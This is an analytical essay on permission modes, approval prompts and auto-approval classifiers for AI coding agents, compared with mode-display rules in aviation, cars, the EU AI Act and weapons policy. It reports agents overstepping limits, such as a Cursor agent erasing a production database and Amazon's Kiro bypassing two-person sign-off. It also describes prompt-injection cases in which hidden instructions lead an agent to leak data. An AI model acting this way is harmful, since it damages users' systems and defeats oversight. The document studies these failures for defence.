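Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three permission levels for GitHub's Copilot agent in VS Code. New sessions normally start in Manual. In Assisted, a language model judges each action and refers those it does not approve to the user. In Allow all, every action runs without confirmation. The user can change the level from a menu in the chat box, and a warning appears the first time they use Assisted or Allow all. If an organisation blocks a level, it stays in the menu but the user cannot select it. This is better than removing it, because the user can see that the level exists and that somebody has blocked it.

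A user can change the permission level indirectly by choosing where a session works. In part of VS Code, a session can work in a separate copy of the project, called a worktree, and these sessions always use Allow all. The worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the original files, but Allow all also covers commands and outside tools that may affect things outside the copy. A user who chooses a worktree to be careful therefore also gives up the approval prompts.

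The rules for terminal commands also have a misleading value. If a user sets the command for deleting files to "false", Copilot has to ask before running it, though the user might expect Copilot never to run it. Copilot can still approve a command set to "false" without asking if the command is read-only or runs in the sandbox.

In GitHub Copilot, "autopilot" means different things in VS Code and in the terminal. In VS Code, it approves all of the agent's actions. In the terminal, according to GitHub, it means that the agent keeps working without waiting for its next instruction. Permissions there are separate, and a user who enters autopilot chooses between enabling all of them, which GitHub recommends, and continuing with limited ones. With limited permissions, Copilot refuses any action that needs approval, whereas autopilot in VS Code would run it.

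The terminal version also has a command, "/allow-all", that grants every permission for the session. Entering it again does not withdraw them. Someone who expects the command to be a toggle could enter it a second time and believe that the prompts were back, which is an error state of the kind that Degani and Heymann defined. Shift+Tab also works differently here than in Claude Code. GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists a cycle of standard, plan and autopilot, so the key presses that a Claude Code user has learned for reaching a mode do not transfer.

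The names of these modes have changed quickly. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) listed the levels in VS Code as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Anthropic has also renamed a mode, and its *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* tells users that Manual was formerly "Ask before acting". Printing the old name beside the new one is an easy way to help people who learned the old one. The shared word "Manual" also helps people who move between these products, though each product still has its own list of actions that need approval.

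### Changes the user did not make

An agent's behaviour can change even when the user changes no settings. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an opt-in feature. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described asking before every file edit and shell command as "a safe default". On 7 August the company announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. Its weekly release notes, *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), also reported the change. By November, auto was the built-in starting mode on every plan, except for organisations that use a configuration for American health-privacy law. An October update to the August announcement said that auto would also become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

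People who had chosen a different default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Everyone else got a notice in the product the first time a session started in auto mode. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session, where later output can easily push it out of view. VS Code has the better design, a card that stays until the user dismisses it.

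Anthropic therefore gave notice both before the change and when it happened, as the NRC recommends for control rooms, at least to users who read its announcements. But a user who missed both notices would mainly notice that the prompts had stopped. For months, a session without prompts had meant that the agent was doing nothing that needed approval, but now it could also mean that the classifier had approved something.

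Anthropic argued that the new default is safer, based partly on a study of 1,053 paid testers. Even if that is right, the change gives users a different job. In auto mode they mostly set boundaries in advance and check the results, rather than judging actions before they happen as they do in Manual mode. The notice has to make this clear as well as name the new mode.

Companies and administrators can also change the configuration remotely. If an administrator turns off auto mode, a session that is already running leaves it and displays "auto mode disabled by settings". In older versions of Claude Code, a running session kept auto mode until it ended, so the administrator could believe that nobody was using it when some sessions still were. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a similar control for Copilot, which fetches the organisation's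 settings automatically. Because these switches restrict the agent, a user who has not heard about them will usually meet an unexpected prompt or refusal, which is much safer than an unexpected action.

The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode normally runs on a particular Claude model, but Claude Code substitutes another if that model is unavailable or the organisation has excluded it. Reviews can also move between Anthropic's servers and separate requests sent by the user's own copy of Claude Code. When a session permanently falls back to sending its own requests, Claude Code shows a notice about the charges, but only on accounts that are charged for them. The user may have to start a session with a special option and search its log to find out which model reviewed a command.

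Different models may well classify the same command differently, so substituting one for another could matter. Most users could do little with the model's name, so they may not all need a message about the change. An administrator who has tested one classifier and forbidden others has good reason to want the name, and a log is a reasonable place to record it. If the classifier returns no verdict, the user does need to know, and Claude Code normally blocks the action.

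Many of the behaviours in Anthropic's documentation apply only from a certain software version, and two developers on the same team may be running different versions. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey who had this problem discovered it when the computer rejected an entry, but a developer may get no message when a mode behaves differently.

### What the incident records add

Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. The largest category, with 261 incidents, was boundary violation, in which an agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In one example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Insufficient control, in which users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent, accounted for 81 incidents,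 including the Replit deletion.

The totals provide little information about coding agents in particular. Wang and colleagues defined agents broadly, including chatbots, voice assistants and image editors, and 170 of the 261 boundary violations happened at low autonomy, where the user was involved in each step. In one, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. Failures that attract attention are also more likely to appear in public records, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that their counts measure how common each failure is.

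Wang and colleagues argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has configured the agent, as well as on the model. This is plausible, and their examples illustrate it well. But incident reports rarely record which approvals an agent needed, so they could only divide the cases into low and high autonomy. Their records generally don't show which permission mode was active when something went wrong, or whether the user knew. They also write that users lack controls between handing over a task completely and shutting the agent down. That fits many of their cases better than it fits Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, which offer so many of these controls that the problem is explaining them.

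Two of the incidents involve the access that an agent's credentials give it, which permission modes do not cover. A coding agent in the editor Cursor was doing a routine job on a test system when it used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed it to delete the company's production data, and the agent erased the database and its backups in about nine seconds. In December 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

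In both cases the agent got its access from credentials that people had created for other purposes. A status bar could have shown the correct permission mode without showing what the token or the engineer's account could do. A list of every credential and its powers might help a careful user, but nine seconds is too short to read one. A token that could manage only domains would have prevented the deletion in any permission mode.

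## Does approving each action keep the operator informed?

The main argument for approval prompts is that they make an agent wait for its user's answer before it acts. Without one, an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. A prompt shows the user an action while it is still easy to stop, and lets them decide. The user may have information the software lacks, for instance that a folder called "old" holds the only copy of a client's records.

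People can catch an agent's overreach through approval prompts when they pay attention to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60 per cent of this overreach and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the task needed. However, reviewing actions was their only task during the simulated day, and the whole study took about 11 minutes.

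### Why people stop reading

Habituation is the gradual loss of attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Approval prompts encourage it because most of them look alike, concern harmless actions and interrupt other work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, so respondents may well be less careful than they said. However, 76.6 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

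Inattentive users can also change an agent's settings. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 agent users chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. That choice expands what the agent may do from then on, and the user may not have read the request.

Some users switch off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Users who switch off prompts may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

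### What one prompt leaves out

Even a careful operator can judge only what the approval prompt shows. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

What happened earlier in a task can matter as much as the command being approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the approval prompt that the file contains the raw rows.

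Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5 per cent. A fourth version reorganised the same facts around the combined consequence, and participants approved 24.2 per cent. This last improvement may be due to chance, because each version had only 20 participants. Participants took a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision with the fuller versions, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional prompt.

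A prompt shows even less of the agent's wider configuration. It does not list the actions that a rule allowed to run without approval, or show what else the agent could do with its credentials. One of Salerno's interviewees wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, and a series of prompts does not provide one.

Refusing a request can leave the operator just as uninformed. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. They could not tell whether its new approach respected the boundary they had tried to set. A refusal normally blocks only the requested action, though the user may have meant to rule out its result.

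### A dangerous command among routine ones

In the study behind its August 2026 change of default, Anthropic measured how often people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

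The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
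| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. A person reviewing this way would therefore catch few of the commands that the classifier misses, although the 5 per cent figure is based on only six refusals.

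Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like habituation, though people who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Habituation during the session cannot explain why about five in six testers approved the command at the start. They may have brought the habit from their own work, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

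That last possibility is a good reason not to apply the 13.6 per cent figure to real work. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer might read more carefully when an agent is near her company's live database. Participants in Hossain's and Yan's experiments had nothing at stake either, but they stopped far more of the bad requests, probably because reviewing was their only task and such requests were common. Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary work in both respects, since its testers were busy coding and only one request was dangerous.

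Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when announcing a change that depended on them. The research vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the results more credible, but no independent team has repeated the comparison. The 75-percentage-point gap is large enough that the classifier would probably still beat inattentive reviewers in a repeat, but it is much less certain how it compares with attentive ones.

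### What usage data can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans, and suggests that people scrutinise plans more. The approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if only three in 100 were bad.

Users may check a plan more carefully than a prompt to approve a single action, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer can reject a plan because she prefers a different library or wants a smaller change, without having checked it for danger. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, researchers would have to hide a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic hid a dangerous command among the prompts, and count how many people caught it.

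Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

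These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if the classifier had prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have done different work. Anthropic did not report whether people in the manual sessions had approved the harmful action at a prompt or had set a broad allow rule that let it through. The comparison is consistent with the claim that auto mode is safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

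The effect of auto mode depends on what it replaces. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For those users, the realistic alternative to the classifier is often no review.

### What the classifier gets wrong

The experiment with testers counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often an earlier version blocked harmless actions. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, a fast first check flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower second check reduced the wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent. At that rate, an agent that took 500 harmless actions overnight would be wrongly blocked about twice. The agent usually tries another route after a block, so a wrongful block typically causes a short delay.

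The same version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

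Anthropic calls this version "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review changes to important production systems themselves.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not make them behave safely. But he points out that the classifier let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but Willison doubts that any classifier could stop every version. His example is a project whose test instructions tell the agent to run a helper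 program. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the program secretly sends out data.

In one condition of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46 per cent of those seven, and these went ahead because the final decision still depended on a prompt.

### Can past choices answer future prompts?

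A system could reduce prompts by learning what its user usually decides. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, in areas ranging from entertainment to finance. For each item of data, they could choose to always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. In five questions, the agent also asked for data that the task did not need.

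Many participants made consistent choices within an area. About 85 per cent either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and a similar share did so for smart-home devices, but only 32 to 44 per cent did so in shopping, finance and travel. Nearly half allowed data sharing at a broadly similar rate in every area they encountered. Wu and colleagues' model used such patterns to predict 85 per cent of participants' lasting decisions correctly. However, it would also have shared about 15 per cent of the data that participants had said never to share.

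People's choices can be consistent and still be poor. Almost all participants (97 per cent) shared unneeded data at least once. Participants shared such data about 78 per cent of the time when they mistakenly thought the task required it, but refused to share it 62.5 per cent of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. A system that learned from these choices would also learn the mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences, because they may result from fatigue or a deadline.

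Participants did respond to the agent's mistakes. On questions that included unneeded data, 79 per cent chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68 per cent on the other questions. The share who chose "always share" at least once was lower on the questions with unneeded data, at 74 per cent compared with 83 per cent, though part of that difference may reflect the smaller number of such questions. Many people evidently noticed unnecessary requests, but Wu and colleagues measured this on the mistaken requests themselves, so the results do not show that one mistake made people more cautious about later requests.

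### Fewer prompts, whole plans or limits set in advance

One alternative is for the agent to ask only before consequential actions, such as deleting something it cannot restore. Operators can't spend half a minute on each of 100 prompts, but they can on five, which leaves time to read the fuller information that helped Hossain's participants. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action. The operator must understand the consequence of the action and also which actions the system treats as consequential. The absence of a prompt means only that some rule or classifier classified the action as acceptable.

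Operators can also review the whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edits give users the most information, while prompts that show a single raw command, the most common kind, give the least. To review a plan, the operator has to know the task well enough to notice a step that is missing or does not belong. They also need to know whether software makes the agent follow the plan. In the invoice example, a plan to send the auditor a summary would have looked correct, because the agent went wrong only after it started.

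Limits set in advance do not require anyone to notice a bad request as it arrives, but the operator has to foresee which actions should never happen. The 35 people in Yan's third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve every action, though Yan added some of the group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133.

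For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive request without interfering with the task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. It was reasonable for the others to keep the choice open, because they did not know what would come up that day. The 35 felt no less in control than the other groups, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much their rules protected them.

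Limits work best where the operator can say in advance that no task will need an exception. The operator also has to understand what each limit covers, since blocking one command may leave another route to the same result. If the system's credentials don't permit a dangerous deletion, a developer does not have to recognise it after answering fifty other prompts that day.

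## What do laws and standards require operators to be told?

Laws and standards can place up to five requirements on a system that shares control with a person. The manufacturer may have to disclose the system's limits, and the system may have to show its current mode, give notice when the mode changes, yield to an override and keep a record of what was active. Airworthiness rules in the United States and Europe require an airliner's autopilot to show its mode, but the EU's AI Act, the broadest law on AI, does not require an ordinary coding agent to show its user which permission mode is active.

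| Rules | Limits | Current mode | Change of mode | Override | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, US and EU | In the flight manual | Yes, including modes armed to start later | Yes, including automatic changes | Yes | Under separate flight-recorder rules |
| Partial driving automation, UN Regulation 171 | Yes, and not only in the manual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manufacturer monitors and reports safety-critical events |
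| Automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 | Car must recognise them and ask the driver to take over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a dedicated recorder |
| Partial driving automation, US | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| High-risk AI, EU AI Act (duties postponed) | In the instructions for use | Not by name, but people must be able to monitor the system | In the instructions, if the provider planned the change | Yes | Yes, automatic logs |
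| Autonomous weapons, US Directive 3000.09 | Through training | Feedback on system status | Not separately | Procedures for deactivating functions | Not among the interface requirements |

### Airliners: show the mode and behave predictably

The US airworthiness rule in eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* covers flight guidance systems, including the autopilot and automatic throttle. It requires an indication of the current mode, any mode armed to take over later, and all transitions and reversions. A reversion is a fallback to another mode, like the automatic switch out of vertical speed mode that surprised many of Sarter and Woods's pilots. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. Degani's cruise control would have failed this requirement because its switches looked the same in two modes that behaved differently.

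The section also covers transfers of control between the autopilot and the pilots. Each pilot must be able to disengage the autopilot quickly using a control on the wheel. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew pushes on the controls against it, as the autopilots at Moscow and Nagoya did. Rosenkrans (2008) reports in *Autoflight Audit* that the current version of the section took effect in 2006, in line with European rules, and was the first revision since 1964.

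FAA guidance suggests boxing or flashing the name of a newly engaged mode for about ten seconds. But Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, even though the display marked each one with a temporary green box. He does not say how Boeing measured this. If the figure is roughly right, a cockpit display can comply with both the rule and the guidance, and pilots can still miss about a third of the changes.

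In one of the pilot reports he cites, a Boeing 737-700 was turning to an assigned heading in December 2007 when it hit turbulence from another aircraft. The system dropped out of the mode that would have stopped the turn. Neither pilot recognised the problem until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

Section 25.1302 is broader and applies to the equipment that pilots use from their seats. eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires the equipment's behaviour, where it matters to the crew, to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to allow them to intervene. The equipment must also help the crew manage mistakes that designers can reasonably expect. Europe adopted its version in 2007. The United States followed in 2013, partly to eliminate differences between the two sets of rules, according to the summary in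 the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*.

*CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains what "predictable" means in practice. A trained crew should be able to tell what the system is doing and why, but need not know its internal logic. Displays should show what the crew has entered, the system's current state, what it is trying to achieve, what it will do next and when it changes state. The action that disengages a mode should not depend on which mode is active. This would have helped the crew who pressed two buttons and still could not leave approach mode. The guidance also gives the example of a single selector that sets either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, which the crew should be able to use without confusion.

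However, EASA limits this part of its guidance to systems that pilots supervise. It excludes "automatic systems", which need little or no human interaction, and refers manufacturers to other guidance for those. EASA's examples include fly-by-wire controls and yaw dampers, which steady an aircraft's nose. MCAS also ran by itself, so it would arguably have been excluded. The exclusion makes sense for a yaw damper that a pilot never has to think about, but not for a system that normally needs no attention yet can move a major control surface after a sensor fault, because the pilot then has to work out what the system is doing.

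### What changed after the 737 MAX

Congress responded to the two crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that act on the flight controls without direct input from the pilot, according to AviTrader's *FAA implements stricter aircraft certification policy following Boeing 737 MAX crashes*. The FAA has also begun to classify key changes to flight controls as "major". Manufacturers make these disclosures to the FAA, but the Act also directs the agency to ensure that flight manuals describe the systems and how crews should respond if one goes wrong. The FAA could therefore no longer agree to leave a system like MCAS out of the manual.

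Another provision deals with Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the fault. The text on govinfo, the US government's document archive, bars the FAA from certifying an aircraft unless the manufacturer's assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions are realistic and based on test data, analysis or another validated method. The ban takes effect only after regulations under another part of the Act are issued. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA was aiming to revise its guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025. The agency says in *Certification Reform Efforts* that it has meanwhile expanded its review of manufacturers' assumptions about pilots.

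Congress also required changes to the aircraft. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes two, a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. Starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest MAX, the agency may not approve a newly built MAX without these features or their equivalents. Two years after that, the requirement will apply to every MAX in operation. Being able to silence a false alert matters because the crews of both crashed aircraft had to deal with false stall warnings as well as MCAS.

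### Driving under the UN rules

UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that choose to apply them, including the members of the EU. The United States is not among them.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which correspond roughly to partial driving automation. The car must show the driver the system's status, monitor whether the driver is still engaged, and give increasingly urgent warnings if the driver is not. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. Manufacturers must also explain what the system can and cannot do in easily accessible material besides the manual, and may not describe it in a way that misleads customers. The ban on misleading descriptions addresses the problem in the AAA Foundation experiment, where accurate training material still misled drivers.

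Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for certain roads. It first applied only up to 60 km/h, but an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation is unusually specific about how the car must show that the system is active. It requires a symbol of a steering wheel or vehicle with an added "A" or "AUTO", or a standard equivalent, and a signal that the driver can notice from the corner of the eye, such as a light around part of the steering wheel's rim.

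If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than that, so some attentive drivers might still respond too late. But the system keeps control in the meantime, so a slow response should end with the car stopped.

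Regulation 157 also requires a dedicated recorder that stores the time of each activation, deactivation and takeover request, along with the reason, such as the driver braking or the system failing. Investigators can use these entries to establish who had control at the moment of a crash, which took considerable effort in the American cases.

### What the United States leaves to manufacturers

In its report on the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found no comprehensive federal guidelines or industry best practices for implementing partial automation safely. The Department of Transportation has published four versions of an automated vehicle policy, but they cover only Levels 3 to 5. Manufacturers have therefore made different choices about how to monitor drivers and where to let the system run.

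Federal rules also do not require cars to record whether partial automation was active. The regulation on crash recorders covers basic data such as speed. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from five seconds to 20 but did not add any data about automation. Ford chose to have its cars record some. According to the NTSB, investigators could not have established that the two cars were in BlueCruise without Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier. Neither car recorded whether the function that adapts cruising speed to the speed limit was on.

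Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, but they can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. Most of these came from data that its cars transmit automatically. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain such a large gap, and concludes that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes. Comparing manufacturers by these totals would penalise the one that detects its crashes best.

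The board set out its recommendations in letters dated 14 April 2026. The NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new car capable of partial automation to record at least the following:

- whether the system was available
- whether it engaged, or refused to
- the alerts it gave the driver
- faults in the automation, driver monitoring, collision warning, emergency braking and lane-keeping functions

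A record of refused activations is useful because a driver can press the button, not notice that the system is still off, and let go of the wheel. A recorder that stored only successful activations would show that the system was off, but not that the driver had just tried to turn it on. Even a record that included refused activations would be only indirect evidence of what the driver believed.

The board also wants cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes, and driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances away from the road. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on setting maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do, designing systems to keep drivers engaged, and ensuring that safety functions such as emergency braking run alongside the automation. The six recommendations do not include a clearer mode display.

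In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked for better recording of automation data. NHTSA planned a step towards new rules on this but dropped the plan in 2025. Since 2022, the EU has required recorders in new models to capture the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB says this would in effect include partial automation. The EU has also required driver distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

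The United States has been stricter about what the car itself must do. A new federal standard for emergency braking, which the NTSB describes as forthcoming, will require cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph. At higher speeds, such as those in the two crashes, the brakes would still have to engage before impact. These requirements would protect even drivers who don't know the system's limits. The NTSB calculates that a car braking as required from 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph, cutting the risk of serious or fatal injury from roughly 76 per cent to under 1 per cent.

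### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products, such as lifts, that other EU laws regulate. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and the management of critical infrastructure.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could affect its performance or create risks, and any changes the provider has planned. They must also describe the human oversight measures and explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

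Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The Act never mentions modes, though an overseer who does not know which mode is active could hardly monitor the system properly.

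An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act leaves most such requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws that already govern them.

Many of the AI agents described earlier fall outside Articles 13 and 14 because they are not high-risk systems. These include coding agents that edit ordinary business software and agents that buy groceries. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by the access a user gives them, so the Replit agent's ability to delete a company's database does not by itself make it high-risk. If an employer sets up a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the agent becomes high-risk, and the employer may take on the provider's duties. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military purposes.

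### Weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. Training must also teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

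The directive's reference to functions is helpful, because an operator may need to stop a weapon from selecting targets while leaving its navigation on. But it does not say how the feedback should look, and it does not require notice of a mode change that nobody commanded. It is also an internal policy, which the department can change without new legislation.

### How anyone checks compliance

An aircraft manufacturer agrees with the regulator in advance how it will show that a cockpit meets section 25.1302. According to EASA, the manufacturer can compare the design with one already approved, describe or analyse it, or try it out with pilots. New, complex or closely integrated features call for more rigorous methods.

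A regulator could count how many pilots notice an automatic mode change in a simulator, but EASA sets no pass mark for these trials. It says there is no validated way to predict how often pilots will make a given error, and that setting an acceptable frequency is not feasible. A trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy. This is a fair account of the science, but it leaves what counts as "predictable and unambiguous" partly to judgement.

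EASA lists three ways for a manufacturer to deal with a possible error, broadly in order of preference: help pilots detect it and recover, make sure its effects are obvious and harmless, or prevent it. EASA also favours designs with fewer modes and recommends guards or confirmations for dangerous errors that pilots cannot reverse, so its order of preference conflicts less than it seems to with the case for removing or blocking dangerous modes before relying on announcements. It is wary of adding too many guards and confirmations, because crews who find them a nuisance may invent ways around them.

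Under the UN rules, an approval authority or a technical service acting for it reviews the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the vehicle before it goes on sale. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards. Most providers of AI for the uses listed in the AI Act will also assess their own compliance. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of weapons and further testing after changes to the system.

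The rules differ most in how far a manufacturer can rely on a manual. EASA says that regulators used to accept designs known to contribute to errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and that this was often inappropriate. A page in the flight manual therefore cannot replace the mode display that section 25.1329 requires. Article 13 of the AI Act mainly requires providers to write good instructions, and a provider can comply even if nobody reads them. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, which should help, but it does not require anyone to test whether those people can predict what the system will do.

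Drivers can get used to dashboard warnings and ignore them, just as they can leave a manual unread. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which people using a system that requires hands on the wheel got a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car repeatedly warned the driver, but the system detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on.
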